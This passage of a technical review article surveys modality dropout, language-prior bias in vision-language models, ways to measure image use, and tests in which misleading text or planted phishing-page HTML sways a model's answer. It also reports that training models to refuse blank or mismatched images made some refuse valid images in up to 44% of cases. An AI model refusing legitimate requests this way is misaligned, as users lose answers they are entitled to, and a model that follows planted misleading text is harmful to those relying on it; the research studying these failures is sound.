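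The error of 0.04 arises because this network can't distinguish a missing input from one that happens to be zero. If it could, it would use weights of 0.5 each, double the remaining one when an input was missing, and make no errors. A lower drop rate also reduces the error with both inputs present. If a tenth of the examples are incomplete, the best weights are about 0.51 each, and that error is below 0.001. The error with one input missing rises from 0.16 to 0.24, still far below the 1.0 of a network that has lost the only input it uses.

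Dropping only one modality teaches the network to rely on the other. If training removes $x_2$ half the time and never removes $x_1$, the best weights are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$.

All of this assumes that the inputs share information. When the answer depends on how the inputs relate, the network can learn little more from an incomplete example than how common each answer is.

### From gestures to speech

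Neverova and colleagues developed the method for recognising 20 Italian gestures from hand video, body pose and speech. They first trained a separate path for each modality, then initialised the fusion to average the paths' predictions. They dropped each channel with a probability of 10% while the shared layers learned connections between modalities. With all inputs present, accuracy was 96.8% both with and without modality dropout. Modality dropout raised accuracy from 38.4% to 92.8% when body pose was missing, and from 84.1% to 92.6% when audio was missing.

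Speech recognition from sound and lip movements gave less encouraging results. Researchers there usually drop video frames, because cameras lose track of a speaker's lips. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, tested this on Mandarin recorded in noisy living rooms. The figures are the share of characters the systems got wrong:

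| Training | Complete video | No video |
|---|---|---|
| Audio only | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Audio and video, no dropout | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| Frames missing from half the examples | 21.7% | 25.6% |
| Frames missing from every example | 23.3% | 25.9% |

Dropout helped when the video was missing but hurt when it was complete. As the drop rate rose, the system's transcripts and internal features also became more like those of the audio-only system. Dai and colleagues conclude that dropping video had increased an existing bias towards audio, as expected from the linear example. To fix this, they add a distillation loss that keeps the network's features close to those of a network trained on complete data. This brought the error back to 21.1% with complete video, and it was 25.5% without video.

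They also cite earlier work in which dropping the dominant modality reduced the bias and slightly improved results on complete inputs. Their own comparison only weakly supports this. A method that removed either all the audio or all the video, each with a probability of 25%, had an error rate of 22.0% on complete inputs, compared with 22.1% for a method that removed only video.

### Recent results

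Three papers from 2026 report accuracy with complete inputs and with an input missing. In *MSNN-LINet*, Clinger (2026) classifies indoor scenes from colour and depth images with a convolutional network that fuses them at every layer. Yang and Zhang predict a shopper's next product from the pictures and descriptions of earlier ones, mostly with transformers. In *Interference-Aware Frequency-Domain Fusion for Multi-Modal Saliency Detection*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) outline the most noticeable object in a scene from a colour image and either a depth map or a thermal image. They use the same probabilities as the linear example, keeping both inputs half the time and each alone a quarter of the time.

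In the table, each pair of numbers gives the score without and then with modality dropout.

| Task and network | Drop rate | Removed at test | Complete inputs | Input missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes, LINet | rising to 48% of examples | colour | 43.5 → 45.2 | 14.4 → 35.7 |
| Products, MM-SASRec | 30% per modality | text | 6.18 → 6.31 | 2.45 → 5.22 |
| Products, IISAN | 30% per modality | text | 6.43 → 6.15 | 1.13 → 3.44 |
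| Objects, ConTriNet | 50% of examples | colour | 0.885 → 0.875 | 0.736 → 0.831 |

The scene scores are percentages averaged over classes, the product scores are the percentage of cases where the right product was in the top ten, and the object scores run from 0 to 1. The gains with an input missing are large in every case. With complete inputs, two networks improved slightly and two got slightly worse.

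Some of the loss on the object task may come from the lower learning rate used in the reported runs, which was chosen because several training runs with dropout failed at the original rate. Zhang and colleagues then added a small router that takes both inputs and divides a fixed total weight between them before fusion. With the router and dropout together, the score was 0.901 with complete inputs and 0.890 with depth alone, better than the original network on both. This fits the linear example, in which a network that can detect a missing input doesn't have to compromise. Without dropout, the router also helped with complete inputs (0.896), but the score with depth alone was only 0.755.

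Clinger's network depended on having both inputs, rather than neglecting one. Without dropout, it scored 43.5% with both inputs but only about 15% with either one, while separate networks for colour and depth scored 36.0% and 37.4%. Each stream had apparently learned features that worked only together with the other's. Part of the drop may also have occurred because the network had not been trained on blank inputs. Dropout raised the single-input scores to 33.7% and 35.7%, still slightly below those of the separate networks.

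Yang and Zhang summarise their results as retention, the share of a model's complete-input accuracy that remains when an input is missing. This measure can be misleading because it can rise while accuracy falls. On a set of beauty products, an extra loss that trained text and image features to predict each other raised retention from 90% to 98%, but accuracy without text fell from 0.57% to 0.51%. Retention rose only because accuracy with complete inputs fell further, from 0.63% to 0.52%.

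### Choosing what to drop, and when

The drop rate can change during training. Clinger compared three schedules with a maximum rate of 48%. With complete inputs, a constant rate gave 43.2%, a delayed start gave 43.8%, and a gradual rise from zero over 30 epochs gave 45.2%. Clinger's explanation is that the fusion weights need to form before the streams have to work alone. However, the differences are small, and Clinger tuned the training settings separately for the gradual schedule and the version without dropout, which may have favoured those two.

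Raising the maximum dropout rate to 80% improved accuracy with colour or depth alone but lowered it to 44.1% with both. At that rate, the network rarely trains on complete pairs. *Negative to Positive Co-learning with Aggressive Modality Dropout* (2025) does not settle whether one rate can suit both single-input and combined use.

Other methods choose what to drop according to what the network currently relies on:

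- *Source-Learned Reliance for Selective Test-Time Adaptation of Multimodal Time Series* (2026) measures the gradients for each modality and drops those with larger gradients more often, while keeping the average rate on schedule.
- *Robust Multimodal Learning via Entropy-Gated Contrastive Fusion* (2025) more often removes a modality that the network's fusion step weights with high confidence.
- *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (2026) trains a robot controller and removes whichever modality received the most attention at the previous training step. The rate rises from zero and then returns to zero, so training ends on complete inputs.

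Removing the dominant modality avoids the problem that Dai and colleagues found with video. Ending training on complete inputs might also undo the kind of compromise that leaves an error of 0.04 in the linear example. But like OGM-GE, these methods suppress the dominant modality even when it dominates because it is more informative, so the network trains less on its best input.

### Why questions about images are harder

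Modality dropout assumes that each input alone is sometimes enough to determine the answer. This isn't true of visual question answering, which is also why gradient blending's separate heads suit it poorly.

If training removes the picture of a green banana and keeps "green" as the target, the model can only learn which colours usually follow the question. That strengthens its language prior, the answer it would give from the question alone. If training removes the question instead, the task is undefined, because "one" or "on the table" would be as reasonable an answer as "green".

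Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, come close to testing the version without images. They trained 27 combinations of network and dataset on text with images, then removed the images. In 26 of them, the result was worse than that of a model trained on text alone. As a baseline for their own method, which edits a network after training, they also trained networks on the same targets with and without the image. The task was to decide whether an image supports a sentence:

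| Network | Change in F1, image missing | Change in F1, image present |
|---|---|---|
| Fusion by cross-attention | +13.6 | −0.9 |
| CLIP (separate image and text encoders) | +2.2 | −1.4 |
| BLIP-2 (VLM with a classifier added) | +4.4 | −0.5 |

Without the image, nobody can check whether it supports the sentence, so the gains in the middle column must come from better guesses based on the wording. That might be useful if a camera fails, but it isn't visual understanding. A model can answer many questions from the text alone. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), the VLM LLaVA answered 54.5% of a set of illustrated science questions correctly with the images and 48.6% without them. Its confidence also matched its accuracy less well without the images.

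Dropping images in this way would probably make a VLM follow text more often when text and image conflict, just as dropping video made speech recognition rely more on audio. This is an inference, because Sui and colleagues didn't test conflicting inputs and no published study appears to have tested this effect directly.

Some variants avoid rewarding the model for guessing. *Perceiving Beyond Language Priors* (2025) masks parts of the text during training, so the model can't easily complete the answer from language alone and the image becomes more useful. The remaining text can still define the task.

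Another option is to remove or replace the image and change the target answer. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) pair each training question with four images in turn: its own, a blank one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong one of a different kind. They train the model to give the usual answer with the right image and to refuse with the other three. Before this stage, they train the connector to match each question with its own image.

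They tested the method on ten VLMs, some of them trained more than once. Before training, when given a blank or wrong image, the models answered as if it supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases. After training, they did so in 3% to 18%. Another model judged the answers, and a comparison with human labels suggests that it overcounts this failure. The training also made models sometimes refuse to answer questions about valid images. This happened in 3.5% to 25% of cases across four training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and in 44% in one run of another model.

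Training a model to prefer the answer based on the image worked less well on its own. Ahmed and colleagues tried a loss built on the quantity

$$\log p(a \mid q, v) - \log p(a \mid q, \varnothing),$$

which is how much the image $v$ raises the probability of the correct answer $a$ to question $q$, compared with a blank image $\varnothing$. The loss rewards the model when the right image raises it more than wrong images do. But the term for the blank image is the same for every candidate and cancels out, so nothing trains the model's response to a blank. The models went on answering without valid evidence about as often as before.

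A model can also learn to refuse at the right moments without getting better at interpreting images. On HallusionBench, which tests whether answers depend on the image, the full method scored 56.7% against the original model's 56.2%, a difference within sampling error.

### A missing input is different from a misleading one

In the linear network with weights of 0.6 and 0.6, the error is 0.16 when one input is missing. If both inputs are present but the second has the wrong sign, the two contributions cancel, the prediction is zero, and the error is 1.0, the same as with no inputs at all. Dropout trains the network to handle a missing input, but the network still cannot identify which of two conflicting inputs is wrong.

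Experiments also show that a model can be robust to corrupted inputs without being robust to missing ones. In the gesture task, Neverova and colleagues compared removing a channel with corrupting it using 50% random noise. Without modality dropout, removing body pose cut accuracy to 38.4%, while adding noise to it cut accuracy only to 93.3%. Modality dropout raised accuracy under noise by just one point, since the noise had done little damage.

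Zhang and colleagues found the reverse with inputs that were uninformative but not zero, such as a uniform or saturated image. They gave a network trained with modality dropout a signal marking which input was missing. Averaged over their tests, it scored 0.883 with only colour images and 0.863 with only depth or thermal images. When an uninformative image replaced a missing one and the signal marked it as present, the score fell to 0.824. Their router did better, at 0.845, because it uses the content of the inputs. Yang and Zhang, who tested only absent inputs, list corrupted ones as an open problem.

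For VLMs, the clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Ahmed and colleagues varied the training examples for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first three columns of figures show how often the model answered as if the image supported the question:

| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, different kind | Refused a valid image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
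| Valid images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Valid and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| Valid and wrong, same kind | 62.4% | 25.4% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on blank images eliminated failures on blank images but barely reduced failures on wrong ones. After training on wrong images of the same kind, most failures on blank images remained. A model can recognise a blank image without considering the question, but it has to compare a wrong image with the question. General practice in refusing was no substitute for training on blank and wrong images. When Ahmed and colleagues used unanswerable questions about valid images instead, the model still failed in 77.3% of cases.

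Even the wrong images in this experiment are only mildly misleading, because they just don't show what the question asks about. A passage describing a clear blue sky as overcast gives the model a competing answer, even though the image is valid. A model could learn to refuse every blank or mismatched image and still follow that passage. Preventing this would probably require training on examples where the text and image disagree, with target responses that identify which to follow or point out the conflict.

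## Why vision-language models learn to answer from text

The theories of joint training describe encoders that start from small random weights and learn a task together, but most VLMs start from a pretrained language model. *When Language Overrules* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists this pretraining as one proposed cause of VLMs' reliance on text, since the language model has usually trained on trillions of text tokens and the image encoder on far less data. If that is right, part of the bias exists before the model receives its first image.

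### What carries over from joint training

The shared error signal carries over best, because it depends on the loss and not on the starting weights. A VLM's loss on each token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives the correct token. The learning signal shrinks as $p$ approaches 1, whichever input made the token predictable. In the caption "A man riding a wave on a surfboard", the model needs the image to predict "man" and probably "wave", but it can mostly predict "surfboard" from the earlier words. If it gives "surfboard" a probability of 0.95 based on those words, the error for that token is only 0.05. The connector and the image encoder then learn very little from it, even if the surfboard fills half the picture.

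A pretrained language model can also adapt quickly to the wording of new training answers. So we would expect easy text cues to reduce the loss first, as in the older theories. Those theories attribute this to how strongly each input is related to the output, whereas here the cause would be the language model's earlier training.

The saddle-point account is only an analogy for VLMs. At the start of instruction tuning, a VLM looks a little like a linear network on its plateau, with text as the branch that already fits the data. But the weights in its image pathway aren't near zero, because the alignment stage has already trained the connector. The image tokens also pass through the same large, well-trained layers as the text, and in the linear theory shared layers shorten the delay.

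Modality competition applies less well to VLMs because it attributes the dominant modality to random starting weights, which can't explain why text dominates so often. Modality laziness occurs only if the model stops making training errors, which is unlikely when it has to predict every word of several hundred thousand varied answers.

The most relevant older result is probably the frozen-encoder test on UCF101, in which a jointly trained classifier made poor use of two good encoders. A VLM that starts with a good image encoder may therefore still fail to use it. *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding* (Long, Oh and colleagues, 2025) cites probing experiments with a similar result, in which language models failed to use visual features that the image encoder had supplied.

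Models trained on images and text together from the start could show how much of the bias comes from pretraining the language model on text alone. A useful comparison would keep model size and data fixed and change only when images are introduced during training. None of the experiments below makes this comparison.

### Guessing from the question

Even before VLMs, visual question answering systems learned which answers usually follow which questions. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces two well-known datasets to this problem. In 2017, Yash Goyal and colleagues released VQA v2.0, which pairs each question with two similar images that have different answers. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice and gets at most one right. In 2018, Aishwarya Agrawal and colleagues built VQA-CP, where the usual answers to each type of question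 differ between the training and test sets, so guesses learned in training tend to fail.

Those systems could learn their guesses from the question-answering data, so changing that data was a reasonable response. A VLM's language model has also learned from its text training which answers to expect. Balanced image questions can make the VLM rely less on these expectations, but are unlikely to remove them.

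### What instruction tuning teaches without the image

Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, tried to measure how much of a VLM's training works through text alone. They scored each training answer twice during instruction tuning, with the image and without it, and tracked how far each score had risen since tuning began:

$$R = \log p(y \mid v, x) - \log p_0(y \mid v, x), \qquad B = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x).$$

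Here $p$ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer $y$, $p_0$ is the probability before tuning, $x$ is the prompt and $v$ is the image. $R$ is the gain with the image and $B$ is the gain with text only. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older VLM with seven billion parameters, the curves for $R$ and $B$ were nearly identical. Chen and Li conclude that the improvement comes from text.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Subtracting one gain from the other gives

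$$R - B = \left[\log p(y \mid v, x) - \log p(y \mid x)\right] - \left[\log p_0(y \mid v, x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)\right],$$

which is the change in how much the image helps. Suppose an answer's log-probability starts at −60 with the image and −80 without it, then rises to −30 and −50. Both gains are 30, but the image still adds 20, as it did before. Equal gains show that instruction tuning hasn't taught the model to get more from its images. They don't show that it ignores them.

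Chen and Li report very little language bias before instruction tuning. But the language model is usually frozen during alignment, so the probability it gives to an answer without the image can't change at that stage, and any gain has to come through the connector.

Preference training gave a clearer result. It uses pairs of answers to the same request and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the version used here, does this without a separate reward model. On RLHF-V, a set of 5,700 human-annotated pairs, the text-only gain for preferred answers overtook the gain with the image. By the equation above, this means the image's contribution to those answers shrank. In the newer Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the two gains were further apart, which Chen and Li interpret as weaker reliance on text.

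### Is the text-only gain just style?

Some of the text-only gain must come from learning what answers should look like. Before instruction tuning, the model in Chen and Li's example describes a photograph in short, repetitive statements. The training answers differ in length, format and tone. A model can learn these differences without an image, so $B$ would rise even in a model that used every image perfectly.

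Several of their results bear on this objection but don't settle it. Penalising $B$ still helped after they added 160,000 human-curated captions from another dataset, so the effect isn't peculiar to one collection of answers, though the new captions have a style too. Freezing the image encoder hardly changed the curves. They take this as a sign that the training objective causes the bias, but the same result would be expected if tuning mainly taught style. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had already been through preference training, so it may have had less style left to learn.

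A direct test would be to split $B$ by word. If the gain were mostly on stock phrases such as "the image features", it would reflect style. Gains on objects, colours and numbers would mean that the model had become better at guessing image content from text. Chen and Li don't report this split. Their best evidence is indirect and comes from what happened when they penalised $B$.

### Penalising the text-only gain

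For instruction tuning, they add the size of the text-only gain to the usual loss:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid v, x) + \alpha\,|B|.$$

They call this language bias regularisation. While $B$ is positive, the extra term pushes down the probability of the correct answer when the image is missing, and the main term pushes it up when the image is present. The weight $\alpha$ is only $10^{-5}$, although a weight a hundred times smaller had a negligible effect. They also tried a version that starts at $10^{-4}$ and decays to $10^{-6}$. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, some of the scores were:

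| Benchmark | Ordinary tuning | Fixed penalty | Decaying penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME (general perception) | 1490 | 1525 | 1526 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 50.1 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| ScienceQA | 66.8 | 69.4 | 69.3 |
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 35.7 | 37.2 | 36.9 |
| TextVQA (text in images) | 45.8 | 46.0 | 46.1 |
| SEED-Bench | 66.2 | 65.9 | 66.4 |
| RealWorldQA | 55.4 | 54.9 | 55.6 |

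The fixed penalty raised 14 of 16 scores and lowered two, SEED-Bench and RealWorldQA. The decaying penalty reversed both losses but lost the small gains on two other benchmarks. Most of the improvements are modest. MME improved by about 2%, and in the 13-billion-parameter model it rose only from 1525 to 1527. In a third model, LLaVA-NEXT-3B, the MMMU score fell from 39.6 to 38.8. These are single scores with no measure of variation between runs, so the smallest differences may be noise. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that the model was using its images more.

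Chen and Li compared this with a loss that rewards a larger gain with the image ($R$) than without it ($B$), $-\log \sigma(R - B)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. That loss did slightly worse on five of six benchmarks. Limiting the text-only gain seems to work at least as well as rewarding the image's contribution.

The human evaluation is better evidence about whether $B$ is only style. Three annotators counted the errors in detailed descriptions of 100 photographs. The model with ordinary instruction tuning made 155 errors and the one with the penalty made 121, in descriptions of about the same length. If $B$ were only style, penalising it probably would not remove a fifth of the factual errors.

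For preference training, they use a stronger penalty:

$$L_{\text{LBP}} = -\log \sigma(-\beta B),$$

with $\beta$ set to 0.1 and the instruction-tuned model as the reference. (The paper also writes this as $-\log \sigma(B)$, which would reward the bias, but the expanded formula beside it has the right sign.) The slope of this penalty is $\beta\,\sigma(\beta B)$. It is 0.088 at $B = 20$, 0.05 at zero and 0.012 at $B = -20$, so the penalty keeps pushing the text-only probability down after the gain has gone, but with less and less force.

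The baseline is a form of DPO with an extra term to stop preferred answers from becoming less likely. On MMHalBench, where a language model judges whether answers contain things that aren't in the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B had an error rate of 59% before preference training, 54% after this form of DPO and 43% with the penalty added. In the 13B model, the penalty lowered the rate from 46% to 42%. It lowered the rate by only one or two points when the 7B model was trained on different preference pairs.

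Long answers benefited most from the penalty. On another benchmark, DPO with and without the penalty gave similar error rates for answers of 16 or 32 tokens. At 128 tokens, the penalty cut the rate from 24.6% to 19.4%, probably because a model writing a longer answer has more of its own text from which to guess the next word.

The penalty doesn't undo the other harms of preference training. The MME score was 1126 with DPO and 1117 with the penalty. Both are far below the 1490 that Chen and Li report after ordinary instruction tuning, if they scored the two experiments in the same way. On MMHalBench, further preference training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's error rate from 44% to 49% with DPO and to 46% with the penalty.

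### Why attention is a poor measure of image use

Inside a VLM, attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step of the computation. Low attention to the image therefore looks like direct evidence of neglect. Wu, Tang and colleagues compare the average attention on a text token with the average on a non-text token:

$$\text{MDI} = \frac{A_T / |T|}{A_O / |O|},$$

where $A_T$ and $A_O$ are the total attention on text and on the other input, and $|T|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of tokens. They call this the modality dominance index. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B it was 33, which sounds extreme. But the average input had 3,584 image tokens and only 119 text tokens, and the image as a whole still received 54.4% of the attention.

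The index is very sensitive to the number of tokens. When Wu, Tang and colleagues repeated the audio tokens ten times in a model that takes sound and text, the index rose from 1.16 to 8.70, even though the repetition added no new information. They attribute the rise to attention being spread more thinly. If the totals $A_T$ and $A_O$ had stayed the same, the index would have increased by a factor of 10, but it increased by a factor of only 7.5. Audio must therefore have received a larger share of the total attention, although the higher index implies that text became more dominant.

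Wu, Tang and colleagues also sorted questions by the index in LLaVA-1.5-7B and removed the images. Accuracy rose from 15% to 20% where the index was lowest and fell from 30% to 10% where it was highest. They argue that the model neglects images most on the questions that most require them. It seems at least as likely that the index does not measure neglect at all, because the model's answers depended heavily on the image in the cases where the index suggested neglect.

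When Wu, Tang and colleagues removed the 90% of image tokens that looked least important, the index fell from 15.6 to 3.5, but the model's accuracy rose only from 33.2% to 33.7%. They describe the index as a diagnostic statistic, not a causal measure of how much a modality matters.

Long and colleagues tested attention against another approach. They run the model with and without the image and compare its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on to the next. In the early layers, the difference is about the same whether or not the image affects the answer. From a certain layer $l^*$ onwards, it becomes larger for questions where the image changes the answer. Their measure, total visual integration, is the average difference from that layer to the last layer $L$:

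$$\text{TVI} = \frac{1}{L - l^* + 1} \sum_{l=l^*}^{L} d\left(z^l_{\text{vis}}, z^l_{\text{blind}}\right),$$

where $z^l_{\text{vis}}$ and $z^l_{\text{blind}}$ are the hidden states at layer $l$ with and without the image, and $d$ is a distance. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers, they put $l^*$ at layer 18.

They then checked how well each measure predicts correct answers on two benchmarks, VLind-Bench and ViLP, where the wording suggests a wrong answer. The figures are rank correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one:

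| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, VLind-Bench | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ViLP | InternVL3-8B, VLind-Bench | InternVL3-8B, ViLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the image | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Change in the output | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Change in hidden states | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.57 |

Attention was useful in one of the four cases. Long and colleagues found that when the language prior is strong, attention can concentrate on a small, irrelevant part of the image. Total attention to the image then looks normal even though the model has missed the relevant part. Still, in a small test, a method that directs more attention to the image raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 50.0% to 52.3%.

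### A Shapley measure of the language prior

A model can depend on its image and still lean on the question too much. In November 2026, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues proposed a measure that separates the two influences. It uses Shapley values, as Xu and colleagues did to measure imbalance, but here the contributors are the tokens of the question and the regions of the image. What they share credit for is how close the model comes to the answer it would give from text alone:

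$$v(S) = \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{LM}} \,\|\, p_\emptyset) - \mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{LM}} \,\|\, p_S).$$

Here $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the model's distribution over possible answers given text alone, $p_S$ is its distribution given only the inputs in $S$, and $p_\emptyset$ is its distribution given neither question nor image. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. A contributor with a positive value moves the model towards its language prior.

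Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 from the question alone, and 0.5 whenever the question is missing. If adding the image leaves the answer at 0.9, the question's value is 0.37 and the image's is zero. If the image cuts the probability of "yes" to 0.2, the values are −0.20 for the question and −0.57 for the image. The question's value turns negative because, without the question, the image had no effect on the answer. The final score, language prior bias (LPB), combines the average value per question token, $\bar\phi_T$, with the average value per image region, $\bar\phi_V$:

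$$\text{LPB} = \bar\phi_T - \left[\ln\left(1 + e^{-\bar\phi_V}\right) - \ln 2\right].$$

The score falls when the image shifts the model away from the answer it would give from text alone. Calculating it doesn't require correct answers, and an approximation reduces the computation enough to score individual predictions.

Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues tested nine VLMs on true-or-false statements about images that contradict common sense. Accuracy was 96% in the tenth of cases with the lowest LPB and 15% in the tenth with the highest. The benchmark almost guarantees some of this difference. When the text-only answer is wrong, a model can be right only if the image changes its answer, so any measure of distance from the text-only answer will track accuracy. The same applies to TVI. On two ordinary sets of yes-or-no questions, LPB predicted Qwen3-VL-8B's errors only slightly better than chance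 (0.63 and 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

A high score isn't always a fault either. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues give the example of asking which colour people associate with stop signs, which the model should answer from what it knows. They also shrank the images for most models until the longer side was at most 160 pixels. Visual evidence is weaker at that size than in normal use, so the models may have had more reason to rely on the text.

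### Training models to use the image more

Both measures can also be used as training objectives. Long and colleagues subtracted a small multiple of TVI from the loss while instruction-tuning LLaVA-1.5 on 60,000 examples. The perception score on MME rose from 1370 to 1400, about the same improvement as from penalising the text-only gain. The extra term rewards any change the image makes to the hidden states, helpful or not, so only the ordinary loss keeps that change useful.

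Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues added LPB to the loss while fine-tuning eight VLMs on 6,000 yes-or-no questions about ordinary photographs. Training has only two contributors, the question and the image, so four runs per example give the exact values. On the statements that contradict common sense, accuracy was 4.5 points higher on average than after the same fine-tuning without LPB. Seven models improved, with Qwen3-VL-2B gaining the most, from 65.6% to 73.6%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 0.4 points. However, this benchmark favours a model that has learned to avoid its text-only answer, and Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues don't report how the fine-tuned models did on questions where common sense is right.

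A method that changes only the prompt has a similar problem. For each of 374 statements that Qwen3-VL-8B had got wrong, a search tried different opening instructions and kept the one with the lowest LPB. This corrected 113 answers. But when there are only two possible answers, any change to a wrong answer makes it right. The search never ran on statements that the model had already judged correctly, where it might have made some right answers wrong.

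Reinforcement learning offers a more natural place to reward use of the image, because the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. But the standard reward checks only the final answer, so every token gets equal credit, as *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) points out. If a model misreads a chart but guesses the right answer, training reinforces the misreading too. The paper proposes using a second model to mark the tokens that contain perception errors, so that training can penalise those tokens.

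*On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) reports that giving the perception tokens more weight made reinforcement learning worse, although a similar reweighting of the loss did not make supervised fine-tuning worse. This is likely because the reward still depends only on the final answer, so the extra weight also strengthens the credit given to misreadings of the image that happen to lead to a correct answer.

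Other methods reward the model's description of the image separately. *Perception Before Reasoning* (2025) scores the description by how well it matches the image, according to a separate image-and-text model, and by how many keywords it shares with a stronger model's description. A description can score well on both and still leave out the detail the question is about. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* describes a reward that avoids this by having the model answer again from its description, without the image. The description is rewarded if the second answer is correct, which favours descriptions that contain the information needed to answer. But if the model can guess the answer from the question alone, even a useless description is rewarded.

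*CPPO* (2026) needs no separate score for descriptions. It makes two altered copies of the image, one that keeps the relevant information and one that removes it. For each token that depends on perception, it compares the model's predictions under the original image, $\pi$, with its predictions under each copy, $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$:

$$s^{\pm} = -\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{\pm}\right).$$

Training then favours predictions that stay the same when the information is still present ($s^+$ close to zero) and change when it is missing ($s^-$ strongly negative). Because the loss covers only selected tokens, the style objection applies less to it than to a penalty on the whole answer. The loss doesn't distinguish a correct reading of the image from a wrong one, so the reward for the final answer has to do that.

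### Language bias in stronger models

Most of the detailed measurements come from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the bias may be fading as models improve. Fang, Chen and colleagues (*When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, September 2026) suggested that the bias is becoming harder to observe in stronger VLMs when the conflict between words and image is simple. They asked five VLMs to fill in a missing word, as in "Some women are playing __ on the beach". Volleyball is the likely answer from the text alone, but in the photograph the women are playing soccer and the men are playing volleyball.

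To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers asked them simpler questions about the same images. They compared cases where a model had kept the wrong word it chose from text alone with cases where the image had corrected it. When the final word was wrong, four of the models still usually recognised that someone was playing soccer (64% to 93% of cases), but they rejected the false alternative, that the women were playing volleyball, in only 16% to 30% of cases. They rejected it in 53% to 61% of the cases that the image had corrected.

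Sometimes a model answered all the simpler questions correctly and still chose the wrong word. This happened more often when the text-only preference was very strong, but the difference in accuracy was only 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points. Fang and colleagues then reworded some captions to weaken the preference without changing what they described, such as by replacing "holding up to her" with "holding in front of her", and found that this could change the model's final word. They selected these examples to show that the effect exists, so the examples don't show how common it is.

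Their remark about stronger models is based on a narrow range of model sizes, up to only 12 billion parameters. Some of their figures support it. Gemma 3 12B answered all the simpler questions correctly on 935 of the 2,839 items, compared with 193 for Gemma 3 4B. The 12B model also lost the least accuracy when the text-only preference was very strong. Long and colleagues compared Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and found that the image changed the hidden states more in the larger ones.

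The trend with size is uneven. On the statements that contradict common sense, Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues measured accuracies between 53% and 55% for the 2B, 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3-VL, and 69% for the 32B version. Molmo2-8B reached 71%, so size isn't the only factor. Even the best of these models was wrong on more than a quarter of the statements, although the shrunken images probably account for some of the errors. None of the three groups tested the largest commercial models, and TVI needs hidden states that the developers of those models don't release.

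Fang and colleagues recommend harder tests, in which the visual evidence is incomplete, ambiguous or spread across the image. They also warn that suppressing the language prior has a drawback, because the prior contains much of the knowledge that makes a VLM useful. Asked the stop-sign question, for example, a model trained never to answer from text would have to find a stop sign in the picture before it could say "red".

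## What decides the answer when text and image disagree

A model's language prior comes from training, so it can conflict with the image even when the only text in the prompt is a question. A caption or retrieved document in the prompt, by contrast, adds evidence of its own. That evidence may well be right when the image is blurred or out of date, so following the text over the image isn't always a mistake.

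Modality-conflict tests record which of the two sources a model follows.

### "Blind faith in text"

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Words or Vision*, tested ten VLMs on 5,500 questions about photographs, documents, mathematical figures and web pages. They paired each question with a correct passage, a misleading one and an irrelevant one. GPT-4o wrote most of the correct and misleading passages. For web pages, the text was the page's HTML code, where a phishing site can plant another company's name. In a sentence before the text, they warned the model that the text might contain errors.

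Their main measure is the text preference ratio. They take the questions on which a model gives one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone. Among the combined answers that match either of these, the ratio is the share that match the text. With misleading passages about photographs, the results included:

| Model | Accuracy, no passage | Accuracy, misleading passage | Text preference |
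|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5% | 28.7% | 85.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 83.0% | 42.9% | 67.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5% | 50.8% | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 70.8% | 27.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9% | 68.2% | 9.6% |

Deng and colleagues call this "blind faith in text". The phrase describes LLaVA-NeXT-7B well, but Claude Sonnet mostly ignored the misleading passages. The ratio also varied by task. For Qwen2-VL-7B, it was 3% on web pages and 70% on mathematical figures.

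Instructions made little difference. Telling Qwen2-VL-7B to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its text preference from 16.8% to 14.2%. In another model, placing the text before the image raised text preference. Models followed the image more often when they were confident in the answer they got from the image and unsure of the one they got from the text, which is hard to reconcile with blind faith in text.

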